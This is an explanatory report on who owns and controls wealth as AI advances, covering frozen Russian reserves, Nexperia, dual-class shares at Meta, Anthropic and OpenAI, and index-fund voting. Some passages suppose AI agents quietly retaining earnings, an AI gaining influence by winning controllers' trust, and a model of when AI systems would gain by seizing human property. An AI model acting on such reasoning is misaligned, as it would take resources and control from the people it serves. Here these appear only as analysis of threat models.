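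He measures the effect on incomes with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. US incomes before redistribution have a coefficient of 0.42. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, it would rise to about 0.75, the figure for wealth today. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

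Trammell sees heavy, progressive taxes on capital as almost the only way to prevent this. Britain's inheritance taxes suggest that a legislature can reduce large fortunes if their owners cannot veto its decisions. But landowners could not take their estates abroad. Owners of short-lived computers and robots can move their capital within a few years by buying replacements in another country, so governments would have to coordinate their taxes.

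### Why houses might lose and private AI firms gain

The gap could widen further because people own different assets. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. A cheap house does not help make chips, robots or energy, and Trammell doubts that the very rich will want to buy one.

The Baumol effect may do little to protect homeowners, even though land is in fixed supply, because little of an ordinary house's price comes from scarce land. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building, which wears out, and in cities from being close to other people, which would matter less if people no longer had to work. Trammell expects exceptional places, such as the most beautiful beaches, to become more expensive, though. Ordinary land might also become valuable eventually, if solar panels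 and robot factories begin to fill the world, but natural resources currently account for only about 5% of global income.

Trammell expects young AI firms to gain the most, and few people can invest in them while they are private. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently. He attributes the trend mainly to technology that outsiders cannot easily value. Large investors can pay experts to examine a firm's secret research, but small investors cannot, and a firm that published its research for them would help its competitors. A more unequal economy would also give firms less reason to go public, because small savers would have little to invest.

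Anthropic's stock market listing goes partly against this prediction, since anyone can now buy its shares. But the company was already worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, so private investors had received most of the gains up to that point.

### Evidence that could decide between them

Millidge and Trammell disagree mainly about who the newcomers will be. Millidge thinks they will be AI agents that keep part of what they earn. Trammell treats AI systems as property whose earnings go to their owners. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected in a comment on Trammell's essay that AIs will probably end up owning the capital themselves, and that the human share will fall to roughly zero.

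The most direct test is whether owners control the profits of businesses that AI systems run. If owners can withdraw the money whenever they want and replace a system that performs badly, Trammell's assumption holds. If these businesses regularly retain their profits for reasons that owners cannot evaluate, wealth is leaking in the way Millidge describes.

Capital's share of national income would show whether the economy is getting close to full automation. In rich countries it has usually been between 20% and 40%, and it recently reached 44% in the main US business sector. Trammell cites a review of 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour in the United States, so wages may keep a large share of income for some time. A rise towards 100% would suggest that the Baumol effect no longer protects workers, but Millidge and Trammell would both expect such a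 rise, so it would not be evidence for one view over the other.

Records of who becomes rich would be more informative. Trammell expects few new fortunes after full automation and thinks large investors will probably still earn higher returns than small ones. Millidge expects new owners to replace old ones repeatedly. OpenAI and Anthropic, founded in 2015 and 2021, show that newcomers can still build enormous companies. But people founded both, and Trammell expects newcomers to lose this opportunity only once AI systems can found companies.

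Lists of rich people would also miss any wealth that AI agents kept for themselves, because people would still be the legal owners in both futures.

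## Assets frozen or overridden by states: Russia's reserves and Nexperia

Millidge and Trammell both describe wealth that changes hands through investment and trade. States can also override an owner directly, even without changing who owns the asset.

### Russia's frozen reserves

Central banks hold reserves of foreign bonds, deposits and gold to support their currencies in a crisis. The Bank of Russia had about $640 billion of reserves when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Within days, Western governments and Japan froze about $300 billion of them.

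On 28 February 2022, the US Treasury barred Americans from dealing with Russia's central bank, through Directive 4 under Executive Order 14024. The EU's Regulation 2022/334, adopted the same day, banned transactions related to managing the bank's reserves. Both measures left Russia as the owner of the reserves but prohibited banks and other companies from carrying out its instructions.

About two thirds of the frozen reserves were at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors and settles their trades. When a bond Russia owns matures, the issuer repays Euroclear, which would normally let Russia withdraw the money. Sanctions forbid this, so Euroclear keeps the cash and owes Russia the same amount. Euroclear's *Results for the first quarter ending 31 March 2026* (2026) notes that these blocked payments are still accumulating. Sanctioned Russian assets on its balance sheet,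 which include some private holdings, grew from €193 billion in September 2025 (Euroclear, 2025) to €202 billion in June 2026.

Euroclear reinvests the cash and earns interest on it. Adding the annual figures from Interfax (2026) to those in Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) gives about €19.4 billion of interest since 2022. The EU holds that these earnings do not belong to Russia, and it takes most of them to support Ukraine. Of the €1.13 billion earned in the first quarter of 2026, the EU received €744 million, Belgium collected €270 million in tax and Euroclear set aside €65 million, according to Belga's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark* (2026). In 2024 the G7 countries also agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion, to be repaid from the assets' future earnings, which Russia itself could not borrow against.

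The Bank of Russia still counts the frozen assets in the reserves it publishes, and Euroclear still records a debt to their owners. A wealth count would therefore show no loss for Russia. But Russia cannot sell these assets, spend them or use them as collateral.

The reserves Russia could still use were mostly gold, which it stores at home, and Chinese yuan. At the start of 2022, gold made up more than a fifth of the total and yuan about 17%. Without the frozen reserves, the Bank of Russia had to defend the rouble by raising its main interest rate from 9.5% to 20% and restricting transfers abroad. The rouble recovered within about two months, helped by energy exports, and Russia continued the war. Although Russia lost the use of nearly half its reserves, it lost much less than half its influence, because its army and its oil and gas mattered more.

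### Why the EU has not taken the money

In 2025 the European Commission proposed using the cash at Euroclear to fund a large loan to Ukraine, which would repay it only if Russia paid for war damage. Russia would have kept its legal claim on Euroclear. Belga's *Interest income on frozen Russian assets at Euroclear falls* reports that the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, opposed the plan and that EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion jointly instead. Belgium worried that it might have to pay if Russia later won in court. Euroclear has only about €9.2 billion of core capital, less than 5% of what it owes to sanctioned owners.

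The EU made the freeze harder to lift in December 2025, when it used emergency powers to block the return of the assets indefinitely. The original sanctions needed unanimous renewal every six months, so a single government could have ended them. Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026) reports that the Bank of Russia challenged an EU regulation in September 2026 because it prevents the bank from recovering €200 billion from Euroclear.

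By August 2026 EU governments were again discussing whether to use Russia's frozen assets (Euronews, 2026, *Once again, the EU grapples with thorny questions on Russian assets*). In November the Commission instead proposed another loan of €45 billion. The EU's ambassador to Ukraine said that adding the assets to the EU's budget talks "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*). A summit later that month ended without agreement on the loan or the budget, and the use of the assets remained in dispute (Eyal, 2026, *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*).

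### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech owns it through a subsidiary, Yuching Holding. Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and controlling shareholder, was also Nexperia's chief executive. In June 2025 US officials warned the Netherlands that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if he stayed in that post, according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025).

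On 30 September the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. The order let the ministry block or reverse decisions at Nexperia (Calatayud and Kirby, *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*, 2025). According to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), Zhang improperly transferred money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity.

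A separate court case, brought by Nexperia board members, went further. In early October, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. According to Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*, Wingtech objected that the first rulings came in a single day and that the judges had not heard its side.

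The Amsterdam Court of Appeal does not regard this as expropriation. Its *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that the shares "are and remain the property of Yuching Holding", which has only lost its majority of votes during the case. The court left Yuching one share so it could attend shareholder meetings and receive information.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers around the world had to look for other supplies. Beijing lifted the ban after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in late October (The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*). The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. But the court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 it upheld them and ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run.

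By then the company had split. Its plant in Dongguan had handled about 70% of its shipments before the dispute, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), and the Chinese business found other ways to get silicon wafers. At Wingtech's request, a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reports that the court also froze Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries.

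| Part of Nexperia | Legal owner | Who controls it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch parent company | Wingtech, through Yuching Holding | Managers and officials under the Dutch court's measures |
| Chinese subsidiaries | The Dutch parent company | Wingtech and local managers, according to the Dutch court's officials |

Each side therefore owns something that the other controls. In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech for an estimated $2 billion in damages (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)). On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to drop two claims in a Chinese lawsuit and to let the court's officials approach possible investors. Fines for non-compliance could reach €300 million (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). The officials say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership, but Wingtech says they proposed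 leaving it with the Chinese business and a minority stake in the rest. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

Wingtech's shareholders have lost much of their wealth. Its shares closed at 33.59 yuan in February, about 30% lower than before the Dutch order (Yicai Global's *Wingtech's Shares Fall After Chinese Firm Loses Dutch Court Case*), and had fallen to 10.31 yuan by 16 November (Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026). Other news about the company may explain part of the fall. Still, market value can reflect a loss of control when investors can trade the asset and know what has happened. Nobody trades Russia's frozen reserves, so they are still recorded at full value.

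### Alipay

Managers can also take an asset away from shareholders. In May 2011, Yahoo, which owned about 43% of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, disclosed that Alibaba no longer owned its payments business, Alipay. Alibaba had moved Alipay to a Chinese company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Ma said Alipay needed Chinese owners to get a licence promptly. Yahoo said it learned of the transfer only afterwards.

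That July, Yahoo and SoftBank, Alibaba's other large shareholder, reached a settlement with Ma's side. Alibaba would receive a share of Alipay's profits, and between $2 billion and $6 billion if Alipay was sold or went public. Yahoo's claim helped it negotiate these terms but was not enough to get Alipay back.

### Ownership as an enforceable claim

An owner usually needs other people to cooperate. The Bank of Russia needed Euroclear to follow its instructions, Wingtech needed to be allowed under Dutch law to vote its shares, and Yahoo relied on Alibaba's managers to keep valuable businesses inside the company. Physical possession gave some protection, since Russia kept its gold and Wingtech could still use the Dongguan plant.

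The same claim can be worth much more in one country than in another. In May 2026 a Moscow court awarded the Bank of Russia more than $250 billion in its case against Euroclear. Euroclear lost its appeal in July and has sued in Belgium to block the award (The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026)). EU law does not recognise the Moscow judgment, so Russia can enforce it mainly against assets in Russia. Euroclear's clients had roughly €16 billion there in late 2025, less than a tenth of the award.

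A simple formula shows how far a claim's value to its owner can fall below the recorded amount:

value to the owner = p × A/(1 + r)^T

Here A is the recorded amount, p is the chance of getting it back, T is the number of years until then, and r is the discount rate. Suppose an owner has an even chance of recovering €100 in ten years, without interest. At a discount rate of 5%, the claim is worth about €31 today, but a balance sheet would still show €100.

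Under advanced AI, people could own 99% of all wealth while AI systems kept the share registers, ran the payment networks and drafted court decisions. Most people's claims to their wealth would then depend on the cooperation of AI systems, much as Russia's access to its reserves depended on the cooperation of Euroclear.

### The argument that people could not defend their property

Some people who write about AI and investment argue that keeping capital will be harder than acquiring it. They expect the value of capital to soar as machines replace workers, and they think small investors could still share in the gains by buying and holding shares in a broad range of companies. But they doubt that these investors could defend what they owned.

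Part of the problem is that owners may lack reliable information. An investor whose devices showed only convincing forgeries might believe that a company had collapsed when its shares were rising, and could not be sure that the police officer or lawyer on the phone was real. Owners might also lose their shares through legal steps they could not understand. For example, majority shareholders could arrange for another of their companies to buy a firm cheaply, or pay themselves large salaries in place of dividends. Many countries ban such abuses, but a small shareholder has to notice them before going to court.

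If a person's labour became worth less than the cost of keeping them alive, a government would also have less reason to defend their property, particularly if AI companies supplied most of its revenue.

Critics of the idea that capital will protect people point to the French nobility, whose property revolutionaries took by force. A defender of the critics' argument replied that force might not be necessary. A closer parallel would be a few nobles who made the law so complicated that the others lost their estates legally.

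The nobility fared better than the comparison implies. The revolutionaries abolished feudal dues and sold the land of nobles who had fled abroad, but most noble families stayed in France, and many kept their estates. The nobles' claims to confiscated land recovered some of their value once people sympathetic to them were back in power. In 1825, the government of the restored monarchy granted about a billion francs in compensation.

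### The argument that property rights would survive

The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He suggests that someone choosing a country to retire to would care more about whether people there obey the law than whether they share the retiree's values. Hanson applies the same reasoning to robots far more capable than people, which would need laws to keep the peace among themselves and could weaken those laws by stealing from retired humans. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett also argues that AI systems able to own property and trade would have a peaceful way to pursue their goals, and so less reason to rebel. Assadi's case for AI property rights rests on similar reasoning.

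Retired people already keep their property without working, although younger people could physically overpower them. The comparison with humans under advanced AI is imperfect, because retired people vote and most workers expect to retire one day, whereas AI systems would not expect to become human.

Recent events give this view some support. EU governments chose to borrow €90 billion rather than use Russia's reserves, even though Russia was waging war on their neighbour. Euroclear holds more than €45 trillion for its clients, over 200 times the value of the sanctioned Russian assets, so it has a strong interest in being seen as safe. Taking control of a company can also be expensive, as it was for carmakers when Nexperia's chips stopped arriving, and European governments rarely do it. ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) gives other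 examples involving subsidiaries of the Russian energy companies Rosneft and Gazprom, all after the invasion of Ukraine.

A state can override one group's property rights without frightening other owners. Euroclear's business income, excluding the effects of the Russian sanctions, rose 8% in the first half of 2026. Its other clients probably did not expect governments to treat them like Russia. In the nineteenth century, the United States protected settlers' property while taking most Native American land. AI systems might similarly respect one another's property but not people's.

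Hanson's argument is therefore strongest if human and AI property are hard to separate. If people and AI systems owned shares in the same companies and relied on the same courts, a seizure aimed at humans would be more likely to damage AI owners too. It would probably harm AI systems less if they had their own companies and ways of settling disputes.

The division of wealth also affects the temptation to seize it. Suppose AI systems act as one group and own a share a of all wealth. They could try to take the rest, with a probability p of success. The conflict would destroy a fraction d of all wealth, and the AI systems would lose everything if they failed. On average, they would gain by trying if:

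p × (1 − d) > a

The table assumes that the conflict would destroy a fifth of all wealth.

| AI share of wealth | Chance of success above which seizure pays |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.25% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 62.5% |
| 80% or more | It never pays |

In this model, human property is least secure when humans own almost everything, because AI systems then have the most to gain by seizing it and the least to lose. A human share of 99% would be reassuring only if AI systems had almost no chance of seizing it. Competition among AI systems would weaken their incentive to try, since each would get only part of what they took and might become the next target.

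## Shares without votes: OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

A person can securely own part of a company and still have no say in what it does. An ordinary share combines cash-flow rights, which are a claim on the company's profits, with voting rights, which are a say in its decisions, especially the election of directors. Companies can separate these rights by issuing several classes of shares. A share's market price depends mostly on its cash-flow rights, so wealth statistics can miss large differences in control.

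### Meta's ten-vote shares

Meta's Class A shares have one vote each and its Class B shares have ten, but both have the same claim on profits. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, owns nearly all the Class B shares. According to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta*, a shareholder proposal, he has 61% of the votes but owns about 13% of the company.

If a fraction e of a company's shares carry ten votes and the rest carry one, the holders of the ten-vote shares have:

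share of votes = 10e/(1 + 9e)

Attendance figures for Meta's May shareholder meeting imply about 342 million Class B shares and 2.2 billion Class A shares (Meta, 2026). That makes e about 13.5% and gives Class B holders about 61% of the votes. They would keep a majority until e fell to one eleventh, or about 9%.

Other shareholders therefore cannot win a vote that Zuckerberg opposes. A proposal on data protection and generative AI chatbots got 21.3% of the votes at the May meeting, according to *Meta AGM Results*. Class B shares had about 66% of the votes present. If all of those votes opposed the proposal, more than 60% of the votes from Class A holders, including fund managers voting on savers' behalf, supported it. On the same assumption, only about 2% of Class A votes supported a proposal on H-1B work visas. These are estimates, because Meta does not publish results by class. PRI's *Give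 Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta* proposes phasing out the extra votes within about seven years.

Shareholders without a majority can still put pressure on a company by selling. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner, whose investment firm owned Meta shares, publicly urged Zuckerberg to cut staff by at least 20% and spend far less on virtual reality. By then Meta's shares had lost most of their value in just over a year. In November Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs, about 13% of the workforce, but Meta kept spending heavily on virtual reality.

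### Why 49% can bring no more power than 1%

Even a holder's share of the votes can be a poor measure of power. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published another measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, in 1954. If shareholders join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, the pivotal holder is the one whose votes bring the total up to the threshold needed to pass. A holder's index is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which that holder is pivotal.

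Suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51.

| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal holder |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 49, 1 | 50, 99, 100 | 49 |
| 50, 1, 49 | 50, 51, 100 | 1 |
| 49, 50, 1 | 49, 99, 100 | 50 |
| 49, 1, 50 | 49, 50, 100 | 50 |
| 1, 50, 49 | 1, 51, 100 | 50 |
| 1, 49, 50 | 1, 50, 100 | 50 |

The largest holder has an index of 4/6, and the other two have 1/6 each. The holder of 49% may be 49 times as rich as the holder of 1%, but the two have equal power because neither can pass anything without the largest holder, and either can supply the votes the largest holder needs for a majority. If the largest holder bought one more percentage point, its index would rise to 1 and the others' would fall to 0.

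The voting threshold also affects how much power a shareholder has. *Don't Be a Dummy* (2010), an article on shareholder voting, considers a company whose four shareholders own 51%, 20%, 19% and 10%. Under majority rule, the largest shareholder has complete control. If decisions require 75%, it needs the support of any two of the others, and its power index falls to 1/2, while each of the others has 1/6.

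Large blocks also gain power when the other shares are scattered among many holders. Suppose one shareholder has 400 votes and 600 others have one each, with 501 needed to win. If shareholders join a coalition in random order, the large holder is pivotal when between 101 and 500 of the others join before it. That covers 400 of its 601 possible positions, so its Shapley-Shubik index is about 67%, although it has 40% of the votes.

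If AI systems directed 40% of a company's votes as one block, and 600 people each voted part of the rest separately, the AI systems would have about two thirds of the power by this measure. If the people voted together, the people would have all the power. In Taylor's argument for wealth share, a human majority could protect its share without coordinating, but a majority of shareholders often has to coordinate to use its votes.

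The index assumes that every order is equally likely, but real shareholders have allies and settled opinions. The Banzhaf index counts the winning coalitions that would lose without a given holder. In the first example it gives 60%, 20% and 20%, so the holders of 49% and 1% still have equal power. Research on British companies found that the Banzhaf index was a better guide to large shareholders' power.

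### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic separated money from votes even more completely when it listed in November 2026. The table draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and the account of the final prospectus in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
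| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes, the same as Class A | None, unless the law requires it |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, before a small dilution from extra shares sold to the public. Together they had 28% of the equity but no general vote. Their shares would gain votes if sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

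*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each co-founder also has about 240 million Class A shares. These give the seven about 9% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but could give away 98% and still keep a say over the Class F share. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still have a majority of the general vote.

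The founders' 50.1% gives them an index of 1 on any ordinary resolution. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days.

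At Anthropic, the general vote elects only three directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Anthropic created the Trust to keep profit from overriding the company's public mission. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which pursues a stated purpose instead of serving particular beneficiaries. The Trust could at first elect one of five directors, and that number grew with time and fundraising.

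The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors. In late October the four in office were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trustees, who do not manage the company, influence it mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

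The right to elect most of the board gives the trust a majority only if the trustees use it. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's charter, one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October. This left three directors elected by the trust and three by the shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties.

The trust's power may also have limits that outsiders find hard to judge. The analysis by loops found nothing in the charter at the time that let shareholders override the trust, but the trust agreement was not public. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees (Stokel-Walker,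 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

Holders of the Class F and Class T shares together elect the entire board, but neither class carries any claim on profits. A wealth count would value these shares at little or nothing, while Amazon's and Google's shares, which carry no vote for directors, would count for hundreds of billions of dollars. People hold all of these shares, so separating votes from value does not change humanity's measured share. But it gives about a dozen people much of the control over a leading AI developer. An AI system that gained their trust could influence the company without owning anything.

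Investors such as Amazon and Google can also have influence through means other than votes. Google supplies Anthropic with computing and financing. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts set conditions for financing and deliveries, and let suppliers act if Anthropic misses its rent. These contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, though he cites no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic.

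### OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI is the best-known case of investors without votes getting what they wanted. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled the company, and investors had bought claims to a capped share of a subsidiary's profits. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

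Microsoft could not vote to reinstate Altman, but on 20 November its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Microsoft had the computers they would need and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. If they had left, the nonprofit would have kept full legal control of a company with almost no employees.

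Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. The board won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an independent review. The review later attributed his dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety.

Wealth clearly mattered in this dispute, although it carried no votes. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft had reportedly yet to pay much of the money it had promised. Employees had a financial motive too, because the crisis threatened an upcoming sale of some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

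But money alone was not enough. OpenAI's other investors also wanted Altman back, and some considered suing, but none could have given more than 700 employees a place to continue their work. Microsoft's influence came more from its computers and its licence than from its financial stake. The board also explained its decision so poorly that employees had little reason to support it. If it had made a persuasive public case, it might have kept enough of them to survive.

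The employees' threat worked because OpenAI could not function without them. If AI systems did most of a lab's work, the staff would lose much of this bargaining power with its board, but the companies that supplied its computing would keep theirs.

### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft received about 27% of it, worth around $135 billion, and kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, leaving about 47% for employees and other investors. OpenAI has sold new shares since then, which may have reduced these percentages, though Stokel-Walker still put the foundation's stake at 26% in November 2026.

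The foundation has slightly less equity than Microsoft, but under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can appoint and remove every director of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also block a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety standards.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, worries that the prospect of profits could sway them. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation added another director, Paul Christiano, who proposed the strategy-stealing assumption. He attends meetings of the business's board as a non-voting observer.

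The foundation has more formal power than a 26% stake would normally give it. But its powers resemble those the nonprofit had in 2023, and they have not yet been tested in another serious dispute with staff and investors. Ordinarily, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

### Small shareholders in a few vast AI firms

If AI concentrates most of the economy in a few companies, small shareholders may have to rely on whoever controls those companies. In one scenario, every investor gives their money to an AI agent and asks it for the highest possible return. The agents that do best early buy or merge with the others. Human organisations often become slow as they grow, but an agent can copy itself, so it might keep growing without becoming less efficient. The economy could end up as one conglomerate in which a few people own enormous stakes and most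 people own very little.

Everyone's investments would have grown in this scenario. But the largest shareholders could use the conglomerate to lobby for laws that favour them, overcharge people for necessities, or eventually take the small shareholders' property by force.

The separation of cash-flow rights from votes makes some of these abuses more tempting. Suppose a person controls a company, owns a fraction c of it, and wants a project that would cost the company L but bring that person a private benefit B. The person gains from going ahead if:

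B > c × L

If Meta lost $1 billion, Zuckerberg would lose about $135 million, because he owns 13.5% of the company. If Anthropic lost the same amount, its founders would together lose about $93 million today, but only about $2 million if they had given away 98% of their shares. The less of a company its controller owns, the more of the loss falls on other people. A controller's reason for accepting a loss need not be selfish, since a founder might accept lower profits to make an AI model safer.

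Company law offers small shareholders several protections. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, all shares of the same class normally receive the same dividend. If a controlling shareholder does business with the company, a court can examine whether the terms are fair, although in 2025 the state made such deals easier to defend. Shareholders who object to certain mergers can ask a court to set a fair price for their shares. Holders of non-voting shares can generally still vote on a change to the company's charter that would damage the particular rights of their class.

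These rights have sometimes stopped a controlling shareholder. In 2016 Facebook (now Meta) planned to issue shares without votes so that Zuckerberg could give away much of his fortune without losing control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

Anthropic introduced its founders' share more openly. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked existing shareholders to approve it. New investors could read the terms and decline to buy. Many investors accept such terms. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

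Those investors have not obviously suffered. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg, technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with one class did slightly worse. This is not evidence that weak voting rights help shareholders, because founders with the most promising companies may be best able to demand extra votes.

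Anthropic's shareholders also have a weaker claim to have profit put first than shareholders in an ordinary company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance their financial interests against its public mission and the interests of the people it affects. Delaware law lets holders of at least $2 million of a listed company's shares sue if directors fail to balance these interests. Most small investors own far less and would have to join together to sue.

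The law generally protects small shareholders' money better than their influence. In 1916 Henry Ford, who controlled the Ford Motor Company, stopped paying special dividends so that he could expand production and cut prices. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10% of the company, sued. In 1919 Michigan's Supreme Court made the company pay shareholders about $19 million, but refused to block Ford's new factories. That year Ford bought the Dodge brothers' shares for $25 million.

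The Dodge brothers could never direct Ford's company, but they used their income from it to help build their own car company. Small shareholders in a vast AI firm could do something similar only if the firm paid out its profits or they could sell their shares, and if other businesses were still worth controlling.

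## Assets run by managers: index funds and AI agents

Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of Anthropic but have no general vote in it. Index fund managers, by contrast, vote shares that they hold for other people. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the S&P 500, on behalf of savers, who own the fund and receive its returns. The firm that manages the fund charges a small fee. The largest managers are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, often called the Big Three. The Daily Signal puts the assets they manage at more than $11 trillion, $10 trillion and $5 trillion respectively. A wealth count credits almost all of that money to the savers.

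### How many votes the Big Three cast

Bebchuk and Hirst (2022), in *Big Three Power, and Why It Matters*, found that the Big Three index fund managers (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) cast about 25% of the votes at S&P 500 companies. BlackRock and Vanguard alone cast more than 20% in 2021. This is the latest count, but it is several years old.

Their share of the votes is larger than their share of the stock because many other owners do not vote. Brav, Cain and Zytnick, in *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process*, found that individual investors cast only 32% of their shares between 2015 and 2017, compared with 80% for all shareholders. If a manager votes all its shares:

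share of votes cast = share of stock held / turnout

Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* puts the holdings of the Big Three index fund managers at roughly 20% of the US stock market. With 80% turnout, they would cast 25% of the votes. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (2026) has a lower figure of 15% to 16% of the S&P 500, which would give them about 19% of the votes at the same turnout.

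Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) estimated that the Big Three could cast as much as 40% of the votes within two decades. If they voted as a block and many small holders had the rest, they would have about two thirds of the power on the Shapley–Shubik index. With 25% of the votes, they would have a third. In this setting, the index for a block with a share w below half is w/(1 − w).

### How they use those votes

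The Big Three usually vote with a company's management. In 2025 they supported about 97% of executive pay proposals at S&P 500 companies, according to Georgeson's *2025 Investor Voting Report*. Semafor reports that Vanguard voted for 8.6% of the board candidates that dissident shareholders nominated, State Street for 11% and BlackRock for 14%. BlackRock opposed 98% of environmental and social proposals, and Vanguard supported none.

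Other investors vote in much the same way. Shareholder support for management proposals averaged 95.6% in 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026), though the ten largest US managers were more supportive than the next 40. The Big Three do not always agree. State Street voted against about 11% of the directors up for election and Vanguard against less than 5%, according to the Forum's *Divergent Mandates* (2026).

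When the Big Three do oppose management, they can decide the result. In May 2021 a little-known hedge fund, Engine No. 1, challenged the board of the oil company Exxon. It owned about 0.02% of the shares, but won three board seats with the Big Three's support (*Stewardship Theater*, 2022).

Bebchuk and Hirst argue that index fund managers have poor incentives to use their votes well. Consider a manager that holds $1 billion of a company's shares and charges savers 0.05% a year. If careful research and voting raised the value of the shares by 1%, the savers would gain $10 million, but the manager's fees would rise by only $5,000 a year. Every competing fund that held the company's shares would benefit too.

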